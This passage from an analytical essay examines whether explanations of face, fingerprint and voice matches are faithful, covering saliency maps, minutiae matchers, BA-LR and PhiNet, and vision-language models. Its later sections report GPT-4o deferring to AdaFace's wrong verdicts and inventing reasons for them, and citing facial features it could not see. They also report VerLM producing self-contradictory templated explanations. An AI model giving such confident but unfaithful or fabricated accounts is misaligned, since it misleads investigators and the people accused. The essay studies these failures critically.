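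However, the similarity is a weak reason for a match. If the network is equally accurate on same-person and different-person pairs, 77 percent accuracy gives a match a likelihood ratio of 0.77 ÷ 0.23, or about 3.3, which is less than two bits of evidence. Guo and colleagues say that the system is not suitable as decisive evidence in court, and propose using it to rank suspects. They estimate that it could narrow a list of 1,000 suspects to about 40 more likely ones when two crime scenes have each yielded two prints.

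Forensic scientists were unimpressed for other reasons. Christophe Champod of the University of Lausanne told Prisco that people had known since the early days of fingerprinting that these shapes are somewhat correlated between fingers. Simon Cole of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that the method would often be useful, because police normally record all ten fingers. Guo replied that nobody had previously measured the similarity systematically or built an automatic system to use it.

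If Champod is right, the discovery was less new than it seemed, which may also be why it was so easy to state. Fingerprint experts already had a name for ridge direction and programs to extract it, so Guo and colleagues could put it on their list of candidates. If the network had relied on something without a name, every reduced version on the list would have done badly, and they would have learned only that the cue was something else. Finding the cue is harder with faces, because no short list of reduced versions is known to contain nearly everything that a face matcher uses.

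### Readable but incomplete explanations

All these explanations leave out most of what the network does. The philosopher John Zerilli, who also helped to develop the double-standard argument, thinks that this is often acceptable. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, considers explanations whose purpose is to let people judge whether a decision was justified. He argues roughly as follows:

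1. As in the double-standard argument, a few beliefs and aims are enough to explain a human decision. A town council that bans tall buildings, for example, can say that it wants to protect the local parks.
2. Such an explanation works because it is brief enough to understand and because it lets us predict what the council would do in other cases. The predictions are also how we check that the stated reasons were the real ones.
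3. An explanation of a network's decision can have both properties. One risk assessment program for offenders used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from a person's age and number of previous convictions.
4. So an explanation that is brief and predicts well is often enough, even if it is incomplete and does not describe how the network calculates.

Zerilli counts saliency maps among the methods that can provide such explanations. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of these maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, which made the networks useless, and then produced the maps again. With some popular methods, the maps hardly changed and still outlined the object in the picture, much as an edge-finding program would. A plausible fake would be even easier to produce for faces because,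 as Lu and Ebrahimi point out, a method could brighten the centre of every face without using the matcher.

A map that stays the same when the matcher is randomized is brief, but it cannot be used to predict anything about the matcher, because the working matcher and the random one will accept different pairs. It therefore fails Zerilli's own condition, and his argument gives us no reason to accept it.

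The test more seriously weakens a claim he makes in passing. He sees no basis for thinking that a network's stated reasons would be less faithful than people's, partly because such networks are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. But a second program draws the map, and it can misdescribe the matcher without anyone intending to deceive. People may not notice the error if the map looks sensible.

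S-RISE and CorrRISE pass the test. Their maps turned into nonsense when Lu and Ebrahimi loaded their network with parameters from unrelated tasks, and when Lu and colleagues used random ones. The maps therefore depend on the matcher, which is a minimal requirement. The inpainting game comes closer to what Zerilli wants, because a good map must predict which pixels will change the matcher's decision.

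Even a map that does well in the game supports only some predictions. If the nose is bright, we can predict that covering it will lower the score, but not what a slightly wider nose would do. The map may not even be much help with another photograph of the same man. When Williford and colleagues made maps for several pictures of each person, the regions that set the person apart from everyone else were mainly the nose and mouth in frontal pictures, but included the eyes in others.

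Zerilli recognises a related difficulty. If many features contribute about equally to a decision, a short list of them will predict badly and a full list will be too long to understand. Face matching seems to have this problem, since agreement on one ordinary attribute, such as nose type, supplies only a small part of the evidence.

He also accepts some explanations that cite the wrong factor. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. He says an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the program's results. That may be true for ordinary cases. But changing only the race in a person's file would not change the result, so the explanation would be as little use in a challenge as the imagined caption about Killinger's jaw.

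Zerilli's best example concerns a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, a method that also works by hiding parts of a picture, to show that the network was responding to snow in the background. Nobody needed to know which property of the snow mattered, because no property of the snow could make the animal a wolf. Similarly, if a map of the Peppermill match had been brightest on two similar baseball caps, Jager would have had a good reason to distrust the match. If it had been brightest on the eyes and noses, he would still have had only two similar faces and a score of 100 percent.

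## Can a matcher be built from features that have names?

The methods described so far start with a finished network and look for reasons afterwards. Some engineers instead start by choosing features that people have words for, then build a matcher that calculates its score only from those. If this works, nobody has to reconstruct the reasons, because they are the features used to calculate the score.

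### Counting points on two fingerprints

Automatic fingerprint matchers use features that examiners had named long before computers. *On-Line Fingerprint Verification* (Jain, Hong and Bolle, 1997) describes a matcher that uses ridge endings and forks, together called minutiae. The program works out which way the ridges run in each small block of the picture, picks out the ridges and thins them to lines one pixel wide. A pixel with only one neighbour on its line is a ridge ending, and a pixel with more than two is a fork. Smudges and creases produce false minutiae, so the program also bridges short gaps, trims short spurs and thins out clusters. It then records the position and direction of each remaining minutia and the shape of its ridge.

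To compare a new print with a stored one, the program goes through four steps:

1. It finds a ridge in the new print with nearly the same shape as a ridge in the stored print.
2. It shifts and turns the new print until these two ridges line up, which moves all the other minutiae too.
3. It puts a small box around each stored minutia and looks inside for a new one pointing in about the same direction. Skin stretches, so the program adjusts the boxes as it goes round the print, to follow the distortion it has met so far.
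4. It counts the pairs, multiplies by 100 and divides by the number of minutiae in whichever print has more.

If the prints have 40 and 36 minutiae and 16 pairs match, the score is 100 × 16 ÷ 40 = 40. In the researchers' tests, two prints of the same finger typically scored about 40, and prints of different fingers about 10. So two prints of the same finger usually leave more than half their minutiae unpaired, and prints of different fingers have a few that pair by chance. The system accepted a finger only if more than half of nine stored prints passed a threshold of 25. Every acceptance was correct, but the system rejected about 16 percent of the fingers it should have accepted.

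This matcher can explain a score by drawing a line between the two points of every pair it counted, and only those pairs. Anyone with a magnifying glass can check whether both ends of a line sit on a minutia. Removing a bad pair in the example lowers the score by 2.5. Sixteen pairs together are strong evidence, even though a single pair is weak, so the explanation is intelligible, faithful and discriminating.

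The matcher's explanation still differs a little from an examiner's. Oblak, Haraksim and Peer (2026), in *AFID*, note that automated matchers rarely use the distinction between endings and forks because it is often ambiguous. The statement "Both prints have a fork here" may be true, but the matcher probably used only the fork's position and direction.

Matchers built from named features have also remained accurate. According to Oblak and colleagues, minutiae-based systems are still the operational standard and are the most accurate on difficult marks from crime scenes. They report that one such system, LFR-Net, ranked the right finger first for 84.11 percent of the marks in a well-known collection. Their own matcher, AFID, which compares embeddings of 768 numbers, scored 67.6 percent on that collection. The gap is only approximate because the figures come from separate tests. LFR-Net also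 uses an embedding of the whole print, which it combines with descriptions of the area around each minutia. Comparing embeddings is still much faster than comparing minutiae.

### Lines beside a score

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *IFViT*, tried to build one system that produces both visible pairs of matching points and an embedding. Their network takes two fingerprints together and estimates which points correspond. No public collection of prints had such points marked, so the researchers took about 25,000 real prints and made rotated copies that looked dry, over-pressed or noisy. Because they made the copies with a program, they knew where every point had moved.

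IFViT uses the corresponding points to align the prints. It then turns their overlapping area, and a smaller patch inside it, into embeddings of 256 numbers each. The final score is a weighted sum of the similarities for the two areas, and the user also gets a picture with lines joining the corresponding points.

On six collections of fingerprints, IFViT's equal error rates ran from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. DeepPrint, the matcher that replaced minutiae with 192 numbers, had higher rates on all six, from 2.1 to 5.2 percent. This suggests that visible correspondences need not reduce accuracy. But Qiu and colleagues trained this version of DeepPrint themselves, on a limited number of fingers, so the result doesn't show that IFViT would beat DeepPrint at its best.

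The lines help align the prints, however, and the score then comes from the embeddings. Alignment does affect the score. Without it, the equal error rate on one collection was 31 percent for the overlapping area and 48 percent for the patch, and with it both fell below 3 percent. But if a suspect's expert shows that three of the lines are wrong, that casts some doubt on the alignment and may not change the score. In the older system, the same objection would have removed three pairs from the match.

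IFViT also loses much of the speed of an embedding. The overlapping area depends on which two prints are being compared, so the system can't store one finished embedding for each finger. Each comparison took 0.46 seconds on the researchers' computer. At that rate, searching the 1.1 million prints that DeepPrint searched in 0.3 seconds would take nearly six days.

### Four facts about a speaker

People describe a voice by the kind of person it might belong to, such as an elderly Scottish woman. *Explainable Attribute-Based Speaker Verification* (Wu, Luu and colleagues, 2024) describes a matcher that compares speakers by gender, nationality, age and profession. It is a concept bottleneck model, which means that it computes its score only from a short list of named features. Classifiers predict the four attributes for each of the two recordings, a program measures how well the predictions agree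 on each attribute, and a simple model combines the four results into a score.

Profession is a reasonable feature to use because politicians and singers talk differently. The speakers were celebrities, so the researchers could look up their professions on Wikipedia. In the most accurate version of the matcher, the classifiers were right about gender 99 percent of the time, age 73 percent, nationality 70 percent and profession 65 percent.

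That version had an equal error rate of 18 percent. On the same recordings, the x-vector system had 3.5 percent, and ECAPA-TDNN, a newer network that also compares embeddings, had 1.8 percent. At these error rates, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 (0.82 ÷ 0.18) with the attribute matcher and about 55 with ECAPA-TDNN.

Better classifiers would hardly help. Even when Wu and colleagues gave the matcher the true attributes, the equal error rate fell only to 15 percent. The matcher can't distinguish two American actors of the same sex and age, because they share all four attributes. The researchers hope to close the gap by adding attributes, but they would need many.

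Some of the accuracy also came from information that the names leave out. When the matcher compared only the predicted labels, treating two speakers' nationalities as either the same or different, its best equal error rate was 23 percent. Comparing the classifiers' full lists of probabilities lowered it to 18 percent. For example, two speakers may both be labelled "Irish", one with a 25 percent chance of being British and the other with a 25 percent chance of being American. The matcher can use that difference, which the caption "same nationality" doesn't show.

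### Multiplying the evidence

Wu and colleagues' matcher scores a match on nationality the same whether the nationality is common or rare among the speakers. Using a likelihood ratio for each trait would correct this. Suppose a threatening phone call and a recording of a suspect share a vocal trait that 1 percent of speakers have, and that speakers who have it show it in 90 percent of recordings. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90. A second shared trait that is just as consistent but found in 50 percent of speakers has a ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. If the two traits are independent, we can multiply the ratios to get a combined ratio of 162.

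The same method can produce reasons against a match. If the caller has the rare trait and the suspect's recording doesn't show it, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1, which divides the odds of a match by about ten.

But traits often go together. If everybody with the rare trait also has the common one, another speaker with the rare trait will show the common one in 90 percent of recordings, as often as the suspect would if he were the caller. The common trait's ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the combined ratio is 90 instead of 162. If the overlap is partial, and other speakers with the rare trait show the common one 80 percent of the time, the combined ratio is about 101. The error from simply multiplying the ratios grows quickly with more traits. If ten attributes all detect that the speaker is a man, and each gets a ratio of 1.8, the product is 357, although the correct combined ratio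 is still 1.8.

Most forensic voice systems avoid this problem by calculating one similarity score and converting it into a likelihood ratio. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) contrasts this approach with systems that model the probability of the features themselves. BA-LR (binary-attribute-based likelihood ratio) attempts something like the second approach with a neural network. As *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes* (Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues, 2023) explains, the network learns to distinguish about 6,000 speakers, but its design forces many of the numbers in its embeddings to zero. A program then replaces every nonzero number with 1. This leaves 205 attributes, each present or absent in a recording.

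Each attribute comes with three probabilities: how common it is among speakers, how often a recording misses it in a speaker who has it, and how often noise or something else produces it falsely. These give a likelihood ratio for each attribute, and BA-LR multiplies all 205:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₂₀₅

A user can therefore see exactly how much each attribute contributed. The idea comes from DNA evidence, where laboratories also multiply the frequencies of separate markers. BA-LR's equal error rate was 3.7 percent on recordings of celebrities, against 1.37 percent for an x-vector system. The gap was smaller on a collection recorded in noisier rooms, where the rates were 4.7 and 3.96 percent.

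Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed (2024), in *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR*, tested the method on Dutch recordings made to resemble police evidence. Its equal error rate was 0.4 to 1.2 percent with a headset microphone and 10 to 12.6 percent on intercepted phone calls, where x-vectors had 8.2 to 11.1 percent. The BA-LR figures are the best from 15 random divisions of the data, so they somewhat overstate the method's usual accuracy.

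The likelihood ratios were much worse than you would expect from these error rates. Forensic scientists have a standard penalty for misleading ratios. A system that always gives a ratio of 1, meaning no evidence either way, gets a penalty of 1. On the intercepted calls, BA-LR's penalty was between 8.8 and 10.2, so a court would have been better off without it. The network was trained mostly on English speech in other conditions, which probably explains much of the problem. Correlations between attributes may also have contributed, because although most pairs were only weakly correlated, even weak correlations can add up across 205 attributes.

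They tried two repairs. One adjusts the total:

log LR′ = α + β log LR

The program sets α and β using recordings of known speakers. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, a ratio of 162 shrinks to about 13. This conversion brought the penalties on the intercepted calls below 0.5, but it treats the product of the 205 ratios as just another score that needs converting.

The other repair gives each attribute its own weight and drops those that don't help. It kept between 101 and 159 attributes and cut the equal error rate on intercepted calls to between 7.2 and 7.8 percent. This was lower than the rate for x-vectors, although the x-vector system had not been adapted to these recordings. The explanation remains faithful, since the weighted contributions still add up to the verdict, but it is harder to dispute. An expert could challenge the claim that one speaker in a hundred has an attribute by counting speakers,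 but an attribute's weight also depends on which other attributes are in the list.

### One speech sound at a time

Two related systems imitate forensic phoneticians by comparing recordings sound by sound. *ExPO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a speech recogniser to divide each recording into 39 speech sounds, plus a category for everything else, such as breaths and laughter. For each sound, the network averages the features it extracts from every occurrence. It then combines these averages into one embedding per recording and compares the embeddings as usual. Beside the overall score, ExPO shows how similar the two speakers were on each sound. In one pair with a score of 0.914, the vowel in "cut" had a similarity of 0.958.

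ExPO was slightly less accurate than an ECAPA-TDNN trained in the same way, with an equal error rate of 1.55 percent on a standard test against 1.28 percent. However, the similarities it displays did not produce its score. To check how much those similarities convey, the researchers used their average as the score, and the equal error rate rose to 6.8 percent. The verdict must therefore have depended on something missing from that average.

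The same group removed the gap in a later system. In *PhiNet* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues calculate the verdict from the sounds alone:

Score = tanh (Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a score for how alike the two speakers are on sound i, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network has learned for that sound. The sums cover only the sounds that occur in both recordings, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. In one pair of recordings of the same person, "n" had a score of 5.44 and a weight of 1. The "h" sounds differed, with a score of −2.22, but had almost no weight, and the final score was 0.997. A lawyer who pointed out the difference in the "h" sounds could learn that it had almost no effect on the final score, and could ask why.

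PhiNet gives high weights to "n", "m" and "s" and low ones to "b", "p" and "h". Phoneticians also regard nasal sounds like "n" and "m" as informative about the speaker, but disagree about sounds like "s".

Even so, the label on a sound is not quite right. The network also takes in the moments just before and after each sound, so what it records under "n" includes some of the neighbouring vowel. Ma and colleagues measured this by removing a sound in two ways. They cut every "n" out of the recordings, and separately they left the recordings alone and dropped "n" from the sums. If the entry for "n" contained only "n", both changes would have had the same effect on accuracy. The effects differed, and the gap was larger when the network had trained on three-second clips than on one-second clips. Training on one-second clips therefore made the labels more faithful to the sounds, but it gave an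 equal error rate of 8.4 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for three-second clips. Training on clips longer than three seconds made both faithfulness and accuracy worse.

PhiNet can report that the two "n" sounds are alike but not in what respect, a limit it shares with the maps with bright noses. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) describes the explanations from such phonetic models as learned similarity scores rather than named acoustic measurements. A phonetician could measure the resonances of the two "n" sounds, but a similarity found this way might not be the reason for PhiNet's score.

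### Sixty-five words for a face

For faces, Neeraj Kumar and colleagues built a matcher from named features in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009). They trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as sex, hair colour and nose shape, and another program compared the 65 results for two photographs. It correctly classified about 84 percent of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was better than competing opaque methods at the time. Six years later, FaceNet made about one-fortieth as many errors on the same collection.

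Much of that difference is due to progress in neural networks, and better classifiers would surely improve a matcher based on attributes. But they are unlikely to close the gap by themselves, because they would face the same problem that Wu and colleagues' matcher had even with perfect labels.

Kumar and colleagues also addressed the shortage of words with "simile" classifiers, which measured how much a part of a face resembled the same part of a particular well-known person's face. Most people would struggle to describe a certain actor's mouth, but they know what "a mouth like his" means if they have seen his films. Together, the attributes and similes were right about 85 percent of the time.

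### Does a readable matcher have to be less accurate?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people give up on readable models too easily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples is a model of three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as a secret commercial program. She also argues that for many problems, many different models fit the data almost equally well. With so many models, there is probably at least one that people can understand, so engineers should look for it before they settle for an opaque one.

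The voice systems seem to be evidence against her view. Ben-Amor and colleagues call the trade-off "well-known". The table gives each system's equal error rate on celebrity recordings. BA-LR used its own selection of pairs, so each system is best compared with its own baseline.

| System | Basis of the verdict | Equal error rate | Opaque baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO | An embedding built from speech sounds | 1.55% | 1.28% |
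| PhiNet | Weighted scores for speech sounds | 4.19% | 2.65% |
| BA-LR | 205 attributes without names | 3.7% | 1.37% |
| Wu and colleagues | Gender, nationality, age and profession | 18% | 1.8% |

ExPO makes about 1.2 times as many errors as its baseline, but it still relies on an embedding. Anybody could follow Wu and colleagues' matcher, but it makes ten times as many errors as its baseline.

Rudin could reply that few people have worked on readable matchers, while thousands have spent years improving opaque ones. The PhiNet results give this some support. The baseline in the table is an ECAPA-TDNN that Ma and colleagues trained the same way as PhiNet. A publicly released ECAPA-TDNN, trained with the usual refinements, had an equal error rate of 1.22 percent. The refinements therefore reduced errors by more than half, a larger difference than that between PhiNet and its baseline. Refinements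 designed for readable models might help PhiNet as much.

Rudin's general argument is weaker here. There are many equally accurate face matchers, because rotating all of FaceNet's embeddings produces a new one every time, but even infinitely many such matchers may include none that people can read. It matters more whether the features useful for the problem already have names. Criminal records consist of named facts such as age and previous offences, and Rudin's evidence is strongest for data of that kind. Fingerprints have minutiae, which examiners chose because they distinguish fingers, and minutiae-based systems are still competitive. The ordinary names for features of faces and voices describe groups of people, but a matcher has to tell apart the members of one group.

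Rudin doesn't require features to have ordinary names, though. She also counts a network as interpretable if it identifies a bird by showing that its head looks like the head in a particular training picture. PhiNet and the similes meet that standard, and the loss of accuracy is much smaller than a tenfold increase in errors.

### Can a reason be intelligible without a name?

BA-LR's attributes are the hardest case. Suppose it reports that attribute 17 is present in both recordings, that 4 percent of speakers have it, and that it contributed a ratio of 20. An untrained person can restate this and ask where the 4 percent comes from. But a suspect can't reply that he doesn't talk that way, because nobody can tell him what attribute 17 is.

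Ben-Amor and colleagues tried to find out what the attributes stand for. For each one, they collected recordings with and without it and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate them using 88 standard acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness. The trees were right between 60 and 97 percent of the time on the training recordings, depending on the attribute, and about 11 percentage points less accurate on new recordings. They did best with rare attributes, which are also the most useful for telling speakers apart. But a tree gives a combination of measurements, and the researchers acknowledge that an expert still has to work out what that combination describes in a voice.

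Millot, Ponchard and colleagues (2025), in *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*, tried to predict familiar traits from the attributes, using short recordings of 79 French speakers. Decision trees that used all the attributes were right about gender 86 percent of the time. They were right about age group 45 percent of the time and about whether the voice was creaky, breathy or normal 49 percent of the time, where guessing among three options would give 33 percent. Using only the ten most helpful attributes raised the figure for gender to 91 percent. So several attributes carry information about gender, but none simply means "woman" or "creaky". The researchers call the nature of the attributes "far from interpretable".

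Their result also matters for the multiplication. If several attributes partly reflect gender, two men will tend to share them, and BA-LR will count some of the same evidence more than once.

Unnamed attributes are harder to check independently than DNA markers, which have no everyday names either. Most jurors couldn't say what a marker is, but another laboratory can measure the same one with its own equipment, which can reveal a mistake by the first laboratory. Attribute 17 exists only as an output of one network. A second expert can check how common it is and how reliably it reappears, but can find out whether the suspect has it only by running the same network again.

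A listening test could show whether such an attribute means something people can grasp. Volunteers would hear twenty recordings with attribute 17 and twenty without it, then sort some new ones. People learn what "hoarse" means in much the same way, from examples. If the volunteers sort the new recordings as the network does, the attribute needs only a name. A suspect could then play the jury other recordings of himself so that they could listen for it.

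## Can a language model put a match into words?

Unlike BA-LR, whose attributes have no names, a language model can name almost any feature of a face or voice. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. An officer can give it two photographs, ask whether they show the same man, and get a paragraph about jaws and eyebrows within seconds. Similar models accept recordings. Most of what they write is intelligible, because anyone can restate or dispute a sentence about a jaw. It is harder to tell whether the sentence is faithful, discriminating or even true.

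A language model can compare the photographs itself and explain its own verdict, or it can explain the score of a separate matcher, such as AdaFace. The same sentence may be faithful in one case and unfaithful in the other. For example, "the jaws have the same shape" is a faithful explanation of the model's own verdict only if the jaws affected that verdict, and of AdaFace's score only if they affected that score. The model usually can't check whether they affected AdaFace's score, because it has no other information about AdaFace.

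### Learning from machine-written explanations

Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *VerLM*, trained a model to do the first job. A face network turns each photograph into an embedding. New layers convert the two embeddings into the kind of input a language model uses for words, with a separator between them. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then writes the answer word by word. The face network and GPT-2 were already trained. The researchers first trained only the new layers, then the whole system.

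VerLM also needed explanations to imitate, and the researchers had another program write them:

1. Llama 3.2, a vision-language model from Meta, described each face separately.
2. The researchers paired up faces and labelled each pair as a match or not.
3. Llama received the two descriptions and the label, summarised the similarities and differences, and explained why the faces did or did not match.

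This produced texts for 79,771 pairs, in a short version of about 53 words and a long one of about 122. Hannan and colleagues report that human annotators checked the texts.

A writer who already knows the answer can make almost any feature fit it. In one published example, Llama's explanation attributed a slight difference in eye colour between two pictures of the same person to lighting or grooming. In another, where the pair was labelled as different people, its explanation used eye colour as evidence against a match. Jager explained away Killinger's eye colour in much the same way.

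The formula for VerLM's training error is

L = L_CE − λH

The first term is large when VerLM gives a low probability to the next word of Llama's text. H measures how widely VerLM spreads its probability over possible words, and subtracting it encourages more varied language. The formula doesn't measure whether the text describes the photograph accurately, such as whether a jaw is really square.

Hannan and colleagues compared VerLM's texts with Llama's using three standard measures of text similarity, and VerLM beat two simpler designs on all of them. This evaluation has the same gap, because a text can resemble Llama's without describing the faces correctly. The measures also don't show how often the verdict is right.

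The descriptions of the 20 pairs in the paper's appendix suggest that VerLM mostly learned a template. Almond-shaped eyes and straight noses appear in the descriptions of both matches and non-matches, so they do not help tell the two apart. Llama described one man as bald with piercing blue eyes, but VerLM described him as having dark brown eyes and mentioned a slight variation in his hair. For another pair, VerLM described both people as having dark brown eyes and a straight nose, then cited eye colour and nose shape as reasons why they were different people. Text that changes so little from pair to pair is unlikely to explain accurately how each decision was made.

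Like VerLM, *FaceLLM* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) uses training text written by a language model, in this case for a model that describes faces.

### Explaining a verdict that is wrong

Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, tried the second job with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. They chose 200 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild. AdaFace had judged 100 of the pairs correctly, and the rest were 50 false matches and 50 false non-matches. They asked GPT-4o about each pair in three ways.

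| What GPT-4o received with the photographs | Correct on AdaFace's false matches | Correct on AdaFace's false non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace's score and verdict, and a request to explain the verdict | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| A score from an unnamed matcher, and a request to explain it | 12 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Neither, only the question whether this was one person | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-4o could therefore tell all these people apart, but it usually agreed with AdaFace when it was given AdaFace's verdict. For false matches, it often listed real differences, such as the width of the jaw, and still concluded that the pair matched. In one case it wrote that AdaFace had aligned the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. GPT-4o had no access to AdaFace's embeddings, so it could only have been right about this by luck. Johansson's volunteers defended photographs they had rejected,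 but they had made a choice themselves and could try to remember it.

These explanations are also almost no evidence that a match is correct. When GPT-4o had AdaFace's verdict, it agreed with all 50 of the correct matches and about 44 of the 50 false ones, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 ÷ 0.88, or 1.1. Without the score and verdict, it accepted all the correct matches and none of the false ones. An officer who wants a second opinion from a language model should leave the matcher's score and verdict out of the prompt.

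### Correct verdicts and invented features

Labeled Faces in the Wild consists largely of news photographs. In *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) used harder pictures from IJB-S, a collection for testing face recognition on surveillance imagery. Half of their 10,000 pairs of still pictures showed the same person, and many included faces at extreme angles.

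In one pair, the first picture showed a face in profile and the second showed it from the front. GPT-4o correctly answered that they matched, citing a broad forehead, a prominent jawline, and similar noses, ears, eyebrows and eyes. It listed the change of angle as a difference and noted that this affected how much of the nose and lips was visible. A jawline has a different outline from the side than from the front, so nobody could confirm from these two pictures that the jaws were alike.

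Sony, Jain and Ross found that GPT-4o's explanations often relied on features that nobody could check in this way or that it had invented. This happened even when the verdict was right, so a high rate of correct verdicts does not mean that the explanations are sound. Someone in Killinger's position would find it much harder to dispute a claim about an ear that the camera never recorded than one about a visible jaw.

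The researchers then gave the models the scores of six conventional matchers, and in a further test they added the matchers' yes-or-no decisions. The models could also answer "uncertain", which counts as a failure in this table.

| System | Same-person pairs correct | Different-person pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with scores | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o with scores and decisions | 75.1% | 98.6% |
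| Gemini 2.5 Flash with scores and decisions | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| A commercial matcher alone | 99.69% | 100% |

The extra information improved the verdicts, but the explanations still often cited generic or uncheckable features. This is unsurprising, because a score of 0.8 is some evidence for a match but contains no information about specific features such as the chin. The commercial matcher did better than either language model but gave no explanation.

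### Measuring the strength of an explanation

Sony, Jain and Ross also tried to measure how strongly an explanation supports a match. Their method uses a likelihood ratio for the text itself:

1. GPT-4o receives 13,200 pairs of faces, this time with the correct answers, and writes an explanation for each.
2. A second program turns every explanation into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a standard statistical method shortens these lists.
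3. The researchers fit one probability distribution to the explanations of same-person pairs and another to those of different-person pairs.
4. A model explains a new pair without having the answer. The researchers divide the probability of this text under the first distribution by its probability under the second, which gives the ratio Λ.
5. They convert the ratio into a score between 0 and 1, Λ ÷ (1 + Λ).

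A text that is nine times as probable under the first distribution scores 0.9. By this measure, GPT-4o's explanations separated the two kinds of pair better when it had both scores and decisions than when it had only the pictures. Scores without decisions did not help. On one measure of how cleanly the two groups of texts separate, where 1 is perfect, the explanations reached 0.22 with the pictures alone, 0.18 with scores and 0.25 with scores and decisions.

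The researchers call their ratio a proxy for the reliability of an explanation, and warn that a consistent text may still contain invented features. An invented detail about a chin can raise the ratio as much as an accurate one. The explanations also include the verdict, so a text containing little more than "these are the same person" might score very well.

Another problem is that the distributions come from texts that GPT-4o wrote when it had the answers. Suppose that with the answers it writes "same jaw" for 90 in 100 same-person pairs and 1 in 100 different-person pairs, a ratio of 90. Without them it might write the phrase for 60 and 30 in 100, a ratio of only 2. Sony, Jain and Ross expect having the answers to make little difference, but this needs testing because GPT-4o's responses about AdaFace's mistakes changed completely when it had the verdict. Researchers could fit the distributions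 to texts that a model wrote without the answers, about pairs whose identities the researchers knew. This would be much closer to a test of whether an explanation distinguishes same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

### Do the words add anything to the scores?

If an explanation contains evidence that the score leaves out, a reader who gets both should judge better than one who gets only the score. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this, with another language model as the reader. The researchers took 200,000 pairs of images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, half of them showing the same person. Four open models, Gemma 4, InternVL3, Ovis 2.6 and Qwen3-VL, each gave every pair a score from 0 to 1 and a written justification. The researchers then passed the output of two models to a third,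 which produced a final score. They tried all 12 combinations of models with four different sets of information.

| What the third model received | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Two scores | 1.17% |
| Two scores and two justifications | 1.22% |
| Two scores and the photographs | 1.08% |
| Two scores, two justifications and the photographs | 1.06% |

Gemma, the best single model, had an equal error rate of 1.30 percent. Combining models therefore helped a little, but adding the justifications made almost no difference, with or without the photographs. Estrada-Real and colleagues infer that the scores already contained most of the information that the third model used. But the justifications may have held further evidence that the third model failed to use.

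The justifications were more useful when a photograph showed several people. In one case, Gemma detected from the two texts that the other models had compared the wrong men, and it rejected their scores. The scores alone could not have revealed that the models had used the wrong part of the image, the same kind of mistake as relying on the snow behind the wolves.

An explanation can be much more misleading when it describes the right two faces. Gemma gave one pair of different people a score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. It added, "The jawline and cheekbone structure also align closely, suggesting they are the same individual." Estrada-Real and colleagues praise this text as specific, grounded in the pictures and consistent with the score. It may be all of those things, but the similarities it listed were not enough to tell the two people apart. The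 researchers remark of another false match that an accurate description of shared features can support the wrong conclusion. How people respond to such confident prose is a separate question that needs experiments.

The models also do badly when false matches have to be rare. At a false match rate of 0.01 percent, Gemma missed 21 percent of same-person pairs, and none of the 48 combinations did better. Three dedicated matchers, AdaFace, LVFace and MagFace, missed about 6 percent. This may be partly because the language models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

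By equal error rate, the language models seem far more accurate than the dedicated matchers, the best of which had a rate of 5.57 percent. One reason to be careful with this comparison is that the photographs have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. If Gemma recognised a senator from captioned pictures, for instance, its remarks about his cheekbones would not explain the match.

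The dedicated matchers also did far worse than usual. On tightly cropped versions of photographs from the same collection, Sony and colleagues found that AdaFace missed only 0.9 percent of same-person pairs at the same false match rate. Estrada-Real and colleagues' AdaFace missed 6.05 percent at a false match rate of 0.1 percent and 6.13 percent at 0.01 percent. A much stricter threshold normally raises the miss rate by more than that. The near-constant rate suggests that about 6 percent of the same-person pairs failed for a reason other than the threshold, perhaps because the cropping program picked the wrong face. With better crops, the dedicated matchers might well have won on both measures.

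Language models did worse in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), which tested nine open models on two other collections of faces. The best, FaceLLM, had equal error rates of 5.13 and 29.46 percent, and none was nearly as accurate as a dedicated matcher. These models were much smaller than Gemma 4, so the results do not contradict Gemma's, but they show that accuracy depends heavily on the model and the pictures.

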